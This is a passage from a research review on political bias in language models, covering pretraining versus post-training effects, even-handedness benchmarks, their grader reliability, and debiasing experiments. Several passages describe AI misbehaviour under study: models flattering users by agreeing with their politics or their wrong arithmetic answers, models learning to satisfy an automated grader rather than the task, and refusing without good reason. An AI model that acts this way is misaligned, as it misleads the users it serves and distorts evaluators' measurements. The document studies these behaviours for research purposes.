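Another explanation is that Ceron and colleagues measured whether a model's stances followed the same pattern as its training text, while Bladon and Bent measured how strong its preferences were. A base model with faint preferences that matched the pattern in its training text would get a high correlation in the first study and a nearly neutral score in the second. Both results could then be true of a single model if post-training strengthened its preferences.

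Ceron and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their base models gave rather weak signals, and the OLMo 3 base model had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight policies. Part of the weakness may come from the test, since base models don't reliably answer questions. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), an OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 political questions, which isn't good evidence that it opposed every policy.

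Most of the base models in Bladon and Bent's study answered with an A or a B, although Mistral's put only 0.04% of its probability on the two letters. A model can answer in the right format without understanding the dispute. Bladon and Bent averaged over both orders of the countries, so a model that always chose A would look neutral, as it would on the shuffled Political Compass Test. They accept that their test may miss preferences in base models.

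Forcing a choice also affects how partisan chat models appear. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which used politicians' social media posts to assess models' political stances, post-trained models gave neutral answers more often than their base models did. The share of neutral answers rose from 3% to 22% for Gemma 3 12B, from 5% to 16% for Qwen2.5 14B, and from 0% to 11% for a Llama model. This may be because developers deliberately train models to be neutral. Bladon and Bent's chat models couldn't choose neutrality, and they showed stronger preferences than most of the base models. Post-training may therefore make a model less willing to take a side but strengthen its preference when it has to choose.

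A test's results could also depend on how widely it varies its wording. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly or number. They asked each question directly 30 times, then in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. One version of OLMo 3 nearly always named the monarch, whatever the setting. It also tended to pick 42 when asked directly for a random number, but usually not when the number was for something like a raffle ticket. Vo and colleagues call a bias deep if it persists across settings and shallow if it doesn't.

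| Stage of OLMo 3 7B | Questions with a deep bias | Questions with a shallow bias |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most deep biases were present before post-training, which added many shallow ones. If political preferences follow the same pattern, a test that averages over many wordings, like Ceron and colleagues', should mainly detect what pretraining produced, while a test with one standard format should also detect much of what post-training added. Qwen's behavior fits this account in one respect, since its preference for China mostly disappeared from its answers when the format changed to a short explanation. Still, preferences about butterflies may be a poor guide to political ones.

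However, better measurement can't fully explain Qwen's results. Strengthening a faint preference should not change its direction, but Qwen's base model scored slightly below zero. Unless that score was badly inaccurate, post-training did more than strengthen an existing preference.

### Choosing among learned dispositions

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects among characters the model has already learned. It may select among partisan dispositions in the same way. If post-training makes a nearly neutral model write like China's supporters by default, the model can become strongly partisan without learning anything new about China.

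Qwen's treatment of invented countries gives this idea some support. When Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with fictional ones, Qwen's chat model favored Zhaodong most (+0.88) and Bretherland least (−1.03). Mistral's chat model ranked Bretherland highest and put Zhaodong well below neutral. The developers are unlikely to have trained either model on these names. The models probably learned in pretraining which names sound Chinese or English, and post-training then affected how they treated each kind.

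Qwen's preference for China also varied by opponent. It exceeded 4 log-odds against Japan, the United States and France, but was only 1.11 against Venezuela and 0.78 against Indonesia. A general preference for China should have been about equally strong against every country. The pattern looks more like favoring one bloc over another, which would require having learned something about which countries are allied. Baichuan favored China only against Venezuela and Indonesia, so Chinese developers don't all produce models with the same preferences.

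Comparing a model's internals before and after post-training gives more direct evidence. *From Leniency to Suspicion* asked models whether social media posts were true and varied the poster's job, for example from line cook to accountant. In OLMo 2 32B, probes could identify the job almost perfectly at every stage, including before post-training. A lower-status job shifted the base model's answers toward "true" but shifted them toward "false" after fine-tuning on examples. Post-training therefore reversed the effect of something the model already represented, which is the kind of change needed to explain Qwen's scores.

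The post-training recipe also mattered. Tülu 3 70B and Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 70B started from the same base model, but only Tülu's responses became more suspicious of people with lower-status jobs. The effects were smaller than one percentage point and concerned social class rather than party. This kind of selection can therefore happen, but these results don't establish that it explains a large political preference.

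If post-training selects from what a model has learned, training with no political purpose could still change its politics. In 2024, Fulay and colleagues tested something close to this by training reward models, which score possible replies, to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained three sizes of Pythia on each of four collections of facts, including scientific questions and claims about things described in Wikipedia, after removing the little political content they found. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average.

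These results don't establish that the left is more truthful. The truth-trained models preferred right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty, and their preference for left-leaning statements was especially strong on labor unions, which isn't mainly a question of fact. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both statements in each pair and may have made one side's more convincing. Fulay and colleagues also tested whether the models were responding to style, for instance if false and right-leaning statements both contained more negative words. Style seemed to explain the result for only one of the four collections.

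*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that developers' usual goals, such as making a model harmless and honest, rest on values that overlap with those of the left. That could explain some of the lean in ordinary assistants. The argument is less convincing for models trained only to prefer facts, since preferring correct answers about chemistry doesn't depend much on moral values.

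The left lean may also come from the base model. Pythia's pretraining set had the highest share of left-leaning documents in Ceron and colleagues' study, and truth training may have brought out associations the model learned there. Training the same models to prefer falsehoods would help test this. If they then leaned right, the left lean would depend on the training for truth, but if they still leaned left, it would probably come from the base model.

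A later experiment shows that reward models can keep values from their base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same human preferences with the same settings. They then scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The same difference appeared in the pretrained models. During training on about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed and then stabilized without closing. With about 100,000 comparisons or more, it mostly disappeared, although a similar gap remained between these models and one built on Qwen.

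These values don't line up neatly with political parties. In a test based on moral foundations theory, existing reward models built on Llama favored words about both fairness, a liberal value in that theory, and authority, a conservative one. Still, the experiment shows that changing the base model changed the result even when the preference data stayed the same. Tülu and Meta's chat model share a base model, and their results differed with their post-training, so neither stage alone determines what a model ends up favoring.

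The weakness of the selection theory is that it fits almost any outcome. Base models have learned from so many kinds of writers that, whatever an assistant does, someone can say the base model already contained it. A researcher could test the theory by removing most pro-China writing from the pretraining text and then applying the same post-training. The resulting preference for China should be much weaker if post-training only selects, but nearly as strong if post-training creates the preference by itself.

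## Training models to be even-handed

Developers can train against a political bias without knowing which stage of training produced it, but they have to decide what to aim for. A common aim is even-handedness, which means treating matched requests from opposing sides equally well. An even-handed model that writes a polished speech for gun control would also write an equally polished one against it.

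Even-handedness differs from neutrality, since each of those speeches takes a side. It also differs from accuracy, because a model could put the same number of invented statistics in both speeches.

The three aims conflict when the evidence favors one side. Suppose one user wants an essay arguing that human activity has caused most of the recent global warming, and another wants one arguing that it hasn't. The evidence strongly supports the first claim, so a model can't make both essays equally well supported without misrepresenting the science. It can still put the same effort into both. If a third user asks what is causing the warming, a neutral answer would be misleading.

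An even-handed model should apply the same standard of evidence to both sides, even if the verdicts differ, and be equally plain with each about evidence it may not welcome. It should tell an anti-nuclear campaigner that nuclear power has caused far fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity as readily as it tells an oil executive that burning fossil fuels is warming the planet.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

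Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 American political topics. These include requests for essays, stories, jokes and analyses. In a pair about healthcare, for example, one request might be to argue that the Democrats' policies are better, and the other to argue that the Republicans' are.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two answers. According to Anthropic's documentation of the method, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, this grader judges arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, stories on originality and craft, and explanations on accuracy and thoroughness. It then chooses between "A is better," "B is better" and "similarly helpful." A pair passes if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%, and a model's score is the share of pairs that pass.

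In a November 2025 comparison of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The comparison may have favored Claude because its system prompt asked it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

The grader also recorded how often answers acknowledged the opposing view. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged it in only 35% of its answers, so it was even-handed mostly by arguing well for whichever side the user asked for. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a model's own lean.

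Scores have risen since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The improvement came from more equal treatment of requests to write funny political stories and to persuade the user. Refusals also fell, from 5.1% to 2.1%.

A score of 98.3% means about 23 of the 1,350 pairs failed, compared with about 69 for the earlier model. But the score doesn't show which side got the better answer in those pairs. If all 23 favored Democrats, the model would have a small but consistent bias, whereas an even split would suggest the failures were random.

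### How far to trust the scores

Anthropic used its own model, Sonnet 4.5, as the grader, so it checked a sample of the results with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%. But most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

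The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The choice of grader matters because a model that writes a rousing speech for one party and a polite summary for the other is not treating them equally.

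An outside test gives some support to the recent scores. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a machine-run news site, reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 a score of 99% in October 2026. The site then tested Sonnet and Haiku on 36 matched prompt pairs of its own, and a grader from outside Anthropic judged them even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. The sample is small, so a model that treated only 92% of pairs evenly would still pass all 36 about one time in twenty.

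OpenAI published its own test in October 2025. It contains about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One user might ask why the government lets greedy landlords exploit tenants, and another why it punishes people for owning property. A grader model checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

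OpenAI's test therefore covers whether a model amplifies a user's slant, which Anthropic's mostly leaves out. If a model joins in one user's attack on landlords and another's attack on regulators, its two answers may be equally helpful, but OpenAI's grader should mark both down. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had less political bias than any of its earlier models, with a reduction of about 30%.

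OpenAI also graded its own models. Both companies' scores still have some value, especially since Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions for others to use. But each company chose which kinds of bias to count, and a developer could improve its score by training on requests like those in its own test.

### What the rules ask for

Anthropic asks Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Claude should be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would accept. It should stay accurate, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its models contains much the same guidance.

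This guidance doesn't require balance on the cause of global warming, because there is an empirical consensus about it. But the model has to judge where a consensus exists, and partisans often disagree about that too. A model could follow the guidance and still be biased if it recognized a consensus more readily when the left liked the conclusion.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, is based on faithfulness to what people intend. The October 2026 version ordinarily treats a user's instructions as the clearest guide to that intention. A model that follows this rule has good reason to write a one-sided speech on request. It is harder to decide how far to adjust an answer when a user has only mentioned voting Republican, because the user hasn't asked for an adjustment.

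An executive order of July 2025 told US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful about facts and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, but the model may still produce partisan text when a user asks for it. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to put these requirements into their contracts. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicized its work on even-handedness while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI."

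The order covers what the government buys, not what companies offer the public. It requires truthfulness and neutrality, but the climate example shows that an answer can't always provide both. Its examples of ideological dogma, such as diversity, equity and inclusion, all come from the left, so a model could avoid them all and still favor the right.

### What users see as neutral

Developers could instead let users judge. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) gives further results from the Dartmouth and Stanford study. Both Republicans and Democrats thought most models leaned left. People saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's, and rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral on average.

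When asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish it because doing so "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable." The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and people rated it as left-leaning.

The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. Google's model gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided. People found the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the model. A short instruction therefore changed how people saw the models without further training.

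Perceived neutrality is a reasonable goal for the death penalty, where people may agree on the facts and disagree about values, but not for questions where one side has the facts wrong, because that side may see an accurate answer as biased. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, calls neutrality "not a panacea" and says that some facts and principles should outweigh perceptions of slant. Hall also points out that neutral answers may reinforce the status quo. For example, an even summary of whether to abolish the death penalty may not change readers' views, which helps those who want to keep it.

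### Learning fairness from slanted examples

Anthropic also trains for even-handedness directly. Since early 2024, it has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written descriptions of Claude's character. In one description, Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic's post doesn't compare models with and without this training, so its scores can't show how much the training helped.

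In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) did run such a comparison, on a harder problem. Human raters and automated graders have biases, so a developer may have only slanted examples to train on. Harris and colleagues tested whether a model could still learn to be even-handed if each example came with a label describing its slant.

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on answers to thousands of political requests, with each answer written in one of four editorial styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The baseline was trained without labels, another version with the correct label on each request, and a control version with labels shuffled at random. In the final test, the researchers gave the models Anthropic's 1,350 pairs with a label that had never appeared in training, "UNBIASED."

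| Version of the model | Pairs treated evenly | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Slanted answers, no labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Slanted answers, shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Slanted answers, correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

Correct labels raised even-handedness by 15 percentage points over the baseline. Shuffled labels made no difference, so extra text in the prompt doesn't by itself explain the improvement. The model apparently learned how answers vary with the slant in the label and extended the pattern to a label with no slant.

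This fits the earlier example of averaging over partisan writers, in which a cue about the writer changes a model's answers. Labels let the model associate the slant with a particular editor, when it would otherwise have to learn the slanted answers as its normal way of writing.

The labels recovered only about half of the 32 points lost through the slanted training. A developer would have done better on this measure by not training on the slanted answers at all, so the method is useful mainly when biased feedback is unavoidable. Because Claude Haiku 4.5 did the grading and the closely related Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training answers, Harris and colleagues treat the results as evidence of the effect's direction but not its precise size.

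### Changing how models write about "us" and "them"

A user can still assign a partisan persona to a model that is fair by default. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, had five models write sentences beginning "We are" and "They are," first without a persona and then as an American liberal or conservative. GPT-4.1 scored each sentence from 0 to 100 for how strongly it favored "us" or disparaged "them." The table shows four of the models' average scores for hostility toward "them."

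| Model | No persona | Liberal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.2 | 68.6 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 76.8 |
| Grok 3 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

Both personas made every model more hostile, and the conservative persona had the larger effect. The liberal persona generally praised its own side at least as much as the conservative one did. In Llama 3.1, for instance, it scored 92.2 for solidarity, compared with 76.3 for the conservative persona.

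These figures describe how models portray partisans, not how real partisans behave. They also depend on GPT-4.1's scores, which differed from human scores by 12.6 points on average. Random errors would mostly cancel out over hundreds of sentences, but if GPT-4.1 consistently rated conservative language as more hostile than equally harsh liberal language, its scores would exaggerate the gap between the personas.

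Prama and colleagues then tried to remove the bias with a training method called Ingroup-Outgroup Neutralization (ION). They collected 3,000 biased sentences written with and without personas. GPT-4.1 wrote a moral judgment of each sentence, then a more neutral judgment that considered several perspectives. They fine-tuned smaller models to give the neutral judgment, then used preference training to make them favor it over the biased one. The following scores are for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters.

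| Persona | Solidarity with "us," before and after | Hostility to "them," before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 → 22.6 | 75.4 → 18.4 |
| Conservative | 93.4 → 24.5 | 95.6 → 35.5 |
| Liberal | 79.1 → 28.2 | 95.2 → 35.1 |

Giving the model a few examples in the prompt was much less effective. With three examples and no persona, solidarity fell only to 49.9 and hostility only to 59.9. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 also improved far more with ION than with examples.

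The models were trained to write judgments of sentences and tested on writing new sentences, so the training carried over to a somewhat different task. It also worked when the model was playing a partisan. Training a polite default assistant might not have that effect. The liberal persona still wrote about justice and equality, and the conservative persona still wrote about tradition.

But GPT-4.1 both wrote the neutral judgments and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to write in a way that GPT-4.1 rates as neutral. After training, their "We are" sentences also often included words such as "pleased," "announce" and "family-owned," which suggests that some came to resemble company announcements. The models may therefore have seemed less hostile partly because the subject had changed, and they may be just as hostile when writing about politics.

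Choosing different pretraining text might also help. When given no persona, OLMoE, a small open model, scored only 20.0 for solidarity and 12.7 for hostility. Prama and colleagues attribute these low scores to pretraining text that left out social media. This is plausible because Hu and colleagues made models much more hostile by training them on partisan tweets. But OLMoE's training text included a large general collection of web pages, and Prama and colleagues didn't train a matching model with social media added.

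### What the training reaches

A model can score perfectly on paired prompts and still apply a partisan double standard. It might write equally good essays for and against a Republican tax plan, yet rate the same paragraph about the plan as more convincing when it is attributed to a Democrat. Anthropic's test would miss this because it compares answers to opposing requests, not judgments of the same text attributed to different people.

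Adjusting to the user may even raise a model's score. Some of Anthropic's prompts reflect how people with different politics might ask for help. If a model supported whatever each user seemed to believe, it would give users on both sides full, well-argued answers. The grader would probably rate these answers as similarly helpful, even though each user would come away with a one-sided view.

The prompts also differ from much of what people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions such as where a candidate stands on an issue. A model could slant its answer by choosing which of the candidate's positions to mention, and there would be no opposing request to compare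 it with. Anthropic's test also covers only single replies to short prompts, so it can't detect a slant that builds over a long conversation.

A model that treats political parties fairly may not treat other groups fairly. Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the models with a reported 99% score for political even-handedness, split points evenly between arbitrary groups in Chen's experiment until it saw a history of favoritism. The two results come from separate studies, and neither shows whether Anthropic's political training affected how the model divides points.

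To find out how broadly such training affects a model, researchers would have to measure several of these dispositions in the same model before and after it. Each study described here does part of this. Anthropic's system card reports on both political even-handedness and self-recognition bias, but mostly for the finished model. Prama and colleagues tested the same models before and after training, but only on how they wrote about "us" and "them."

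Harris and colleagues also tested their labels on accommodation, using a different model and a non-political task. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to check simple sums, often rewarding it for agreeing with a user's wrong answer. The labels described how easily the evaluator would accept such agreement. When the final label described a strict evaluator, the model endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a version trained without labels. Results varied a lot because three of the nine training runs failed to learn the pattern. The experiment suggests that one method can reduce both problems, but not that reducing one also reduces the other.

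A direct test could start with a model that has had ordinary post-training but no political training. Researchers would measure its default political lean, its judgments of identical claims under different party labels, its answers to users who name a party, and how it divides points between groups. They would then train one copy on matched political requests and another on the same amount of nonpolitical writing, and repeat the measurements. If the political training weakened a general habit of taking sides, the double standards and favoritism between groups should shrink along with the unevenness in the model's political essays. If it only taught the model to write for both sides, the essays would become more even, but the other results would stay about the same.
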